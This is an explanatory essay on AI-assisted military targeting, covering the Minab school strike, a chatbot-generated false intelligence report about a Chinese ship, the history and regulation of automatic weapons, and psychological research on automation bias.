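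After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the person did not say how many it had caught, how many false alarms it had raised, or whether it would have flagged the target in Minab. It could not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the two databases.

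In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body that received the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

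The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months by then. In October, officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill then in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a House committee the finished report within 30 days. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

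### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the second case, people caught the mistake in time. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and all later accounts depend on its report.

An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and the officers who received it treated it like any other.

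Two of the sources said that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that it had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately comment.

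The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen looks like it needs checking, but the same claim in the usual format looked as if an analyst had already checked it, and readers could no longer see where it had come from. The Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when they could not tell from a symbol on the display how broad the rule behind it was.

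Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may well be right, but CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. An analyst who had the manifest and did not check the answer against it was careless, but one who had only fragments of intercepted signals might have made the same mistake without a computer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing.

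According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common standard for catching them. The people who caught this one were about to act on the report and had a strong reason to reread it. An ordinary entry on a list of 1,000 targets would rarely get that much attention.

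### Is there time to check?

Suppose a commander wants to attack 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and someone has to review each one during that day.

- Time available: 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 seconds
- One reviewer working without a break: 86,400 ÷ 1,000 = about 86 seconds per target
- Twenty reviewers working in parallel: 20 × 86.4 = 1,728 seconds, or about 29 minutes per target

The commander needs 60 reviewers to keep 20 at their desks around the clock in eight-hour shifts. If a lawyer and an imagery specialist must also each spend 29 minutes on every target, the total rises to 180 people.

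These figures do not show how long anyone spent on Minab. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began, and a review spread over five days would give even a single reviewer about 7 minutes per target. More time is also not enough by itself, because a reviewer with only the old database entry would have approved the school even after 29 minutes. A recent satellite picture might have allowed a reviewer to notice the football pitch in 86 seconds.

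Supporters of targeting software emphasise its speed and coverage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed is useful against a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, and a surprise attack may destroy weapons before the enemy can use them. A computer can also process far more video than any staff could.

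Their other argument is that software could reduce mistakes. Some targeting experts told reporters that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag a site like Minab for a person to examine. This is plausible, because computers can easily compare thousands of old records with newer sources, which is dull work that people do badly. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, makes a similar case from experience. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants a person to make the decision. But all his information agreed, so such a tool could have helped him only if it had data he lacked.

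Critics reply that a person cannot meaningfully approve targets as fast as software can supply them. One of CNN's sources said that AI lets people get to a bad idea faster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work.

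The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, a staff that approves 50 a day makes one mistake every two days, and a staff that approves 1,000 makes ten a day. Software that multiplies the number of targets by 20 would have to cut the error rate to a twentieth to keep the number of mistakes from rising. A system that is more accurate per strike could therefore still kill more people by mistake.

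Summers accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at this speed, and wants them to redesign it rather than give it up. In British doctrine, for example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before the software is fully in place, which judgements like these must stay with people. The proposal is sensible, but somebody would still have to decide how long to spend on each judgement, and that limits how many targets a given staff can approve.

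Feldstein also doubts that more targets bring victory closer. American forces had hit about 13,000 within a month, and in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. As with trucks in Laos, the number of targets hit was easy to report but did not measure what the strikes had achieved.

### Which facts would settle a real case?

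To judge whether people controlled a system like Maven or Lavender, an outsider would need to know:

- how many targets the software proposed, how many people reviewed them, for how long, and how many they rejected
- what the reviewers could see besides the software's output, and how old it was
- how often the proposals turned out to be wrong when someone checked them against evidence the software had not used
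- how often staffs without the software made such mistakes under similar pressure
- what the reviewers had been told the software would check

When reviewers reject only 1% of proposed targets, they may be approving them with little scrutiny, or the list may be very accurate. A commander could find out which by adding known errors to the list, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Psychologists have similarly used planted errors to study how people accept a machine's advice.

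The results of the strikes matter just as much. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. A strike on an empty building may leave no sign that the target was wrong, and the software will then keep the old label for the next list. For Minab, the public knows roughly how old the data were, but not how long the reviewers had or how many of the other targets they rejected.

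## When have weapons been allowed to fire without a person's order?

Every target on Maven's list still needed a commander's approval. With some weapons, a person approves only where and when to switch them on, and the machine then selects what to hit. The contact mines of the 1850s worked this way, and Aegis and Patriot can too in their automatic modes.

Commanders have accepted such weapons most readily under four conditions. A person would have too little time to decide, the target gives off a signal that few other things share, the weapon can reach only a small and known area, and it defends something. The defensive purpose also helps with identification. A fast object heading straight for a warship is probably attacking it, but a ship that a missile finds 400 kilometres away may be carrying grain. Only one of these four weapons, the Phalanx, meets all the conditions:

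| Weapon | Why no person orders each shot | What it senses | Area it can attack | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Only seconds to act | A fast object approaching the ship | About 7 km² | Defend the ship |
| CAPTOR mine | Nobody is there | The sound of a submarine | About 3 km² | Block a passage |
| Harpy drone | The crew cannot see what it finds | Signals from listed types of radar | A zone the crew programs | Attack air defences |
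| Anti-ship Tomahawk | The ship cannot contact it in flight | The radar echo of a ship | Up to about 2,600 km² | Attack ships |

### The Phalanx gun

The US Navy began fitting the Phalanx to its warships in 1980. It is a six-barrelled, 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer, and it is a ship's last defence against a missile that everything else has missed. In automatic mode it works through five steps:

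1. **Search:** One radar sweeps around the ship for moving objects.
2. **Track:** A second radar follows an object and measures its direction, distance and speed.
3. **Threat test:** The computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between set limits.
4. **Fire:** The gun fires 50 rounds a second in the first version and 75 in later ones.
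5. **Correct:** The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them.

The gunners of 1944 could not do the last step, because they had no measurement of how far each shell had missed by.

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second would cross the gun's effective range of about 1,500 metres in 5 seconds. Bullets averaging 1,000 metres per second, fired when the missile is 1,500 metres away, would reach it about 1,150 metres from the ship. If they missed, the gun would have less than 4 seconds to measure the error, correct its aim and destroy the missile, and wreckage from a late hit can still strike the ship.

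The threat test does not include IFF, so a friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at the right speed can count as a threat. The crew has to keep aircraft away or hold the gun's fire. But leaving the gun off is dangerous too, as the crew of the *Stark* found in 1987. In July 2006 a Hezbollah missile killed four sailors aboard the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, whose crew had not switched on its automatic defences. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile about 1.6 kilometres away, roughly 5 seconds before it would have hit.

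The US Army later used the same gun on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Friendly aircraft often flew overhead and people lived nearby, so the Army had an operator authorise firing and used ammunition that destroys itself in the air.

### A mine that waits and a drone that searches

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", entered American service in 1979. The Navy could anchor the capsule in deep water, mainly to block the routes of Soviet submarines. Its hydrophones listened for submarines, and its electronics were meant to ignore surface ships. When a submarine came within range, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in by sound.

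The torpedo greatly increased the area that one mine could cover. If each CAPTOR could attack anything within a kilometre, 50 CAPTORs would close a strait 100 kilometres wide. A contact mine has to touch the hull, so closing the same strait to a submarine 10 metres wide would take about 10,000 mines, and they would close it at only one depth.

A mine fired without a person's order because nobody was there to give one and radio barely penetrates sea water. Lack of time was not the reason, since a mine might wait for months. The limits of radio also meant that a submerged submarine could not have answered an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. The Navy's own submarines had to stay out of the minefield, and their safety depended on accurate charts, as with the mines of the 1850s.

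Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy drone in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. Its crew loads a list of radar types and a search area, then launches it from a truck. The drone circles until its receiver detects a listed radar, then dives and explodes. If the radar is switched off, the drone can break off its dive and resume searching.

A pilot normally fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar that is already transmitting, but a crew can launch the Harpy drone before any radar has switched on. The drone flies at about 185 kilometres per hour and might find a radar two hours later, after travelling several hundred kilometres.

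A radar's pulses are a fairly reliable signature, since hardly anything else sends them. They don't show whether the radar is in a field or beside a hospital, or whether a friendly unit uses the same type. The original Harpy's crew could deal with those risks only by choosing the search area well. The company's later Harop drone has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can look at the target and call off the attack.

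### Did commanders distrust the anti-ship Tomahawk?

In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could attack ships about 460 kilometres away, far beyond the horizon. It flew to the area where a ship was expected and searched with its own radar. The Navy withdrew it in the mid-1990s, and one common explanation is that commanders did not trust it to find the right ship.

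The geometry gave them good reason for doubt:

- Flight time at 245 metres per second: 460,000 ÷ 245 = about 1,880 seconds, or 31 minutes
- Distance a ship covers in that time at 30 knots: 1,880 × 15.4 = about 29 kilometres
- Area where the ship could be: π × 29² = about 2,600 square kilometres

If the sighting was already 30 minutes old at launch, the area was nearly four times as large. Fishing boats, tankers and neutral warships might all be inside it. The missile had a receiver that could recognise some ships' radars, but that helped only if the enemy was transmitting.

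Evidence of what commanders thought comes mainly from naval officers' later recollections, some of which Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, collected in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The officers remembered a reluctance to fire a scarce and expensive missile at a ship that might have left. That reluctance was partly a worry about wasting the missile, which is different from a fear of sinking a neutral ship.

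The Navy kept the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a closely related radar seeker. At the same speed and a range of 130 kilometres, it took about 9 minutes to arrive and had to search only about 210 square kilometres. Commanders therefore seem to have had less confidence in the information they could give the long-range missile than in its seeker.

Two other changes would have counted against the missile even if captains had trusted it. Its main target, the Soviet fleet, was rusting in port by the early 1990s. The Navy had also fired nearly 300 land-attack Tomahawks at Iraq in 1991 and could convert the anti-ship ones to get more. These changes fit the timing better than distrust does, because the targeting problem was just as bad during the decade the Navy kept the missile. No captain ever fired one in battle, so their willingness to use it remains untested.

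### Accidents with automatic guns

On 10 October 1989, in an exercise off the American east coast, the crew of USS *El Paso* used a Phalanx to shoot down a target drone. The gun hit the drone but kept firing at it as it fell towards the sea. Some bullets struck USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and wounding another sailor. The gun was firing automatically, under rules that still counted the falling drone as a threat and did not account for a friendly ship behind it. The exercise's planners could have kept *Iwo Jima* out of the line of fire.

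The cause of the USS *Missouri* accident is less certain. On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired a missile at the battleship, which released chaff. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot the missile down. Meanwhile, the Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired a burst, and four rounds hit the *Missouri* without causing serious injury. A later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf attributes the burst to the gun locking on to the chaff while in automatic mode.

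Some people familiar with the gun doubt that explanation, because chaff drifts with the wind and should fail the speed test. They suspect that an operator fired by accident, but no published evidence supports this, and the official account is better documented. The *Missouri* was 3 to 5 kilometres away, well outside the gun's effective range, but naval Phalanx bullets do not self-destruct and remain dangerous beyond that range.

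On 4 June 1996, west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for it. The ship's Phalanx gun either locked on to the aircraft or followed the tow cable up to it. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that the destroyer's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. The Phalanx selected the wrong object, but a person had released it to fire when the only objects in front of it were the towed target and the A-6, which its threat test could not tell apart.

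In the South African accident, on 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun at the Lohatla training ground swung to one side and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers. Early newspaper reports suggested a software fault, and the case became known as the day a robot gun ran wild. The army's inquiry instead blamed a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism that turned the gun. The official findings give no reason to think that a computer had selected the soldiers as targets. A simpler powered gun could have failed in much the same way, so the deaths are evidence about maintenance, gun design and where soldiers stand during firing.

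### Drones that lose their radio link

The attack drones that both armies use in Ukraine normally have a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. The link often fails near the target, because of jamming or because the drone has descended behind trees and buildings. Engineers therefore added software that can finish the attack:

1. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the video.
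2. The software stores the appearance of the marked patch.
3. In each new frame, it searches for the patch close to its last position.
4. It steers to keep the patch in the right part of the picture until the drone hits.

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. A person has chosen the target, as a pilot does with a homing missile, but if the drone has lost its link to the operator, nobody can stop the attack when a civilian walks up to the target. If the target is a truck, the software may also switch to a similar one beside it.

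Under a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not, after losing communications, select a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone may therefore continue towards the marked truck, but it may not search for another if it loses the first.

There is less public evidence of drones that find their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets on its own. Captured parts can show that a drone has a camera and a powerful processor, but not what its users allowed it to attack. Video of the final dive looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The Turkish news site Anews says of autonomous weapons in general that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

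An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare in Ukraine and says that most systems still have a person in or on the loop. Developers mainly use autonomy for the final approach, to navigate through jamming and to avoid collisions. In a news agency report from November, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), activists similarly said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely deployed.

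Ukraine requires a person's approval in one system used for attack but not in another used for defence. Avengers, which searches video for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, and people have to validate them before anyone fires. That is one every 50 seconds, day and night, so the approval may be hasty. Octopus, a drone that destroys incoming Russian drones in the air, is designed to work without a person's approval for each interception. Like the Phalanx, it defends against attackers that may arrive faster than people can approve shots, but it flies to meet them, so its crew must know which friendly aircraft are in a much larger area of sky.

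Both armies also counter radio jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, as the French F21 torpedo does. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, but jamming cannot break the connection, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact.

### From the 1907 convention to Directive 3000.09

The earliest treaty rules for weapons of this kind came after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Mines had broken loose from their moorings and drifted about the seas off China, where they killed hundreds of fishermen and sailors, many of them after the war had ended. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a convention with three technical requirements:

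- A contact mine laid without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after its layer loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless after it misses.

Countries that laid anchored mines also had to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and announce the danger areas as soon as military needs allowed. The convention limited where and for how long a weapon stayed dangerous, which made it fairly easy to apply to a mechanical device. It did not require a person to order each explosion. Its text covered only "automatic contact mines", which left out magnetic and acoustic mines and, later, CAPTOR.

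The American directive of 2012 covered many more weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials had to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempted weapons from this review if a person supervised them, they defended a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for individual decisions, and they did not select people as targets. The exemption fits the Phalanx almost exactly, and it made written policy of most of the conditions that commanders had long applied.

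The January 2023 revision kept the main definition but removed the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A Pentagon official quoted by MilitarySpot called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". According to Breaking Defense, however, the exemption from senior review now also covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. This addition may matter more than the official's description suggests. A warship's gun protects a crew, whereas an armed robot can drive towards the enemy and then defend itself, so restricting the exemption to defence does less to limit where the shooting happens.

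It is hard to judge how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The update to the directive that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, with a review every year after that. The existing directive requires weapons to stay within a set area, let people end an engagement and resist enemy interference. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire. He also feared that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would close its bases to American forces. News reports from the Geneva conference in November mention no new version of the directive.

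### What the Geneva conference decided

The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding.

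Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, and 163 had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Ukraine was among the countries that backed or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although its army is one of the main users of such technology.

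Russia and the United States opposed an immediate commitment to binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent, and reports that Russian objections about procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. After overnight talks, the delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November, agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The conference's president said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

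### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters argue first that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Yet the law requires that person to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. The Red Cross contrasts this with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The contrast is stronger for a drone that searches a town than for a Phalanx, whose users know quite well what it will fire at.

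A second argument concerns responsibility. If software chooses the wrong person, the commander may say the weapon malfunctioned, and the maker may say the commander misused it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of "erosion of accountability", biased software and unlawful killings. It says further delay would let these weapons become established before any rules exist. Supporters of a treaty also fear that armed groups and criminals will obtain the weapons. A treaty between governments would not bind those groups directly, but it could reduce the number of weapons on the market.

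Many campaigners also object on principle to machines deciding to kill people, even if the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The main legal argument against a treaty is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States therefore prefers something closer to guidelines, with support from Russia, India and Turkey. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, or what an operator must be able to stop. The Hague convention shows that governments can write such limits for particular weapons when general principles seem too vague.

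Opponents of a ban also point to military advantages, which the 2021 Seattle Times article *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* summarises as fewer soldiers in danger and faster decisions. In a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire. This is a good argument against banning all automatic fire, but the leading proposals wouldn't ban all of it. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could remain legal under such rules.

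The two sides' positions overlap more than their votes suggest. The American exemption for defensive weapons also excludes people as targets, and the directive also requires geographic limits and a way to end an engagement. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy in 90 days, whereas joining a treaty creates obligations to other countries. Governments that expect to need these weapons in a major war have an obvious reason to prefer a policy to a treaty.

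Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones would not show whether they need a pilot's approval to attack, because that can depend on a software setting the owner can change overnight. A treaty could require armies to keep records of who selected each target, but an army that broke the rules could withhold or falsify the records.

If the experts fail in 2028, supporters can try the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot veto a proposal. After a 1996 conference under the same weapons convention did not ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments also went outside the convention and negotiated a separate treaty, which opened for signature in 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack.

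## Why do people supervising a machine miss its errors?

American policy and the main treaty proposals rely on a person who can step in when a weapon goes wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people do this. Participants often missed errors they had the information to catch, but in other experiments people ignored machines that were better at the task than they were.

### Long watches and rare targets

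In the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small spots that indicated a surfaced U-boat. According to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, the operators were well trained and eager to succeed, yet they missed more spots the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

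In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's Clock Test, a very simple monitoring task. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer that moved one step a second, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each of the next three. Cutting a two-hour watch to one hour would therefore have lowered the average miss rate only from 24% to 21%, while half-hour watches would have kept it near 16%.

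This result may not apply to every screen. A 1977 report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that such experiments typically used faint, brief signals and simple tasks. One critic, Elliott, noted that nobody had found the same decline in close simulations of radar or sonar search. The wartime operators missed more as time passed, but they were also cold, cramped and tired.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Improving a machine makes its errors rarer, so the people supervising it may miss a larger share of them.

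### When the aid replaces the check

Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. They knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to prompt them, they missed the event 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed the same events 3% of the time. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

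*Automation* compared the same events with and without a computer aid, and traced the students' errors of omission to having the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 of them in a simulator with modern automated displays. The pilots missed more than half of the failures that the automation did not report. When it falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

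These false memories suggest that some people who follow a wrong recommendation do look at the contrary evidence. Some dismiss it, and others don't take it in. An investigator who learns that an operator opened the right display still does not know whether the operator noticed what was on it.

Workload makes a large difference to how many errors people miss. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants did two flight tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engines. They noticed only a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%, but about four-fifths when it switched between the two every ten minutes. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people who had only the engines to watch did not over-rely on the computer. Busy participants seem to have shifted their attention away from the task that appeared to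 be under control, which is sensible as long as nothing goes wrong with that task.

### Ignoring a better machine

The timing of a machine's advice can determine whether people rely on it too much or too little. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, each for three-quarters of a second. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, a computer announced "present" or "absent" before the students answered, and it was right 60, 75 or 90% of the time. The students made errors 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so the researchers concluded that over-reliance was the larger problem.

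A comparison with always obeying the computer suggests a less simple conclusion. If those average rates applied to every group:

- With the 90% computer, students made errors on 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 27 = about 14% of pictures. Always obeying it would have given 10%.
- With the 60% computer, they made errors on 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 27 = about 19%. Always obeying it would have given 40%.

The students used the poor computer fairly well but would have done better if they had followed the good one more often. The researchers found that the computer's reliability made no difference to the pattern of over-reliance, which may be the more serious failure.

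In other experiments, students gave their own answers before they saw the computer's. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the computer's, and received 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten random trials. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment said they trusted themselves more, and some felt they should earn the reward themselves.

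High expectations can also lead people to rely on a machine too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students guessed before starting that a computer would make 14 errors in 200 pictures and that a human helper would make 46. They lost trust in the computer when they saw it fail. Explaining why it might fail restored their trust, whether or not the computer deserved it.

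### Advice from AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw pictures of ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI program or human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of AI recommendations. The rate was 25% for those with slightly more and 16% for those with the most.

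The study's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But the curve shows only how readily people took advice, including correct advice that improved their answers. It doesn't show how often the advice misled them. Participants had also averaged only 53% in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their first answer.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, which could be identified by looking carefully, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%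 after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, because the cadets also did much better at the task in practice (77% against 52%), all attended one American academy, and took the test three years after the civilians.

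The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This would be strong evidence of under-reliance if, as the paper states, the analysis covered only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people, each with five easier pictures and AI advice on four-ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 trials in total, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI had agreed with them. If so, the 45% figure is weak evidence of distrust of AI.

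Experienced professionals can do worse than the cadets. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73%, while those who received only sound advice scored 85%. The study had no untrained group, so how much the training helped is unknown.

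### Time, information and lost skill

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often on the harder pictures. Those pictures had both a shorter time limit and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment could not show whether haste or lack of information caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues left the harder pictures out of their count of automation bias because nobody could have checked the advice by looking.

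The same distinction matters in real cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a poor picture of the air traffic, so more data could have helped them. It would have done little for the officers on the *Vincennes*, who weren't using the correct height for the airliner already shown on their consoles.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice at the job, but has to take over in abnormal conditions, when it is hardest. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

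Later evidence supports her claims about thinking more than those about handling the controls. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely heavily on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. The study tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still fly by hand quite well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument without the computer's help.

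In a larger example from medicine, four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. Doctors then found growths in 22% of the patients they examined without the AI, down from 28% before its introduction. The study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, compared two periods of ordinary practice, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the fall.

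### What a laboratory leaves out

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and can repeat the same error for every participant, which is not possible in battle. But most participants were students and risked almost nothing. In the cafeteria experiment, someone who got 20% of the pictures wrong would have gained about 50 cents by choosing a computer that got 10% wrong.

Researchers also have to make machines fail often, because an experiment with one error in 10,000 trials would take too long. Horowitz and Kahn's participants got wrong advice in about half of the trials. A Patriot operator may never see a false missile track outside a simulator. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore make people look more alert than they would be after months without an error.

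Danger could make people rely on machines more or less. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that soldiers whose lives were at stake would work harder and rely less on machines, and noted that some Gulf War soldiers said they had switched off automated systems. Patriot crews in 2003 faced similar danger but relied on their automated systems. Training and orders probably influenced both groups more than any general human tendency did. An experiment on volunteers working without a commander or colleagues cannot measure those influences.

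### Accidents that no single person causes

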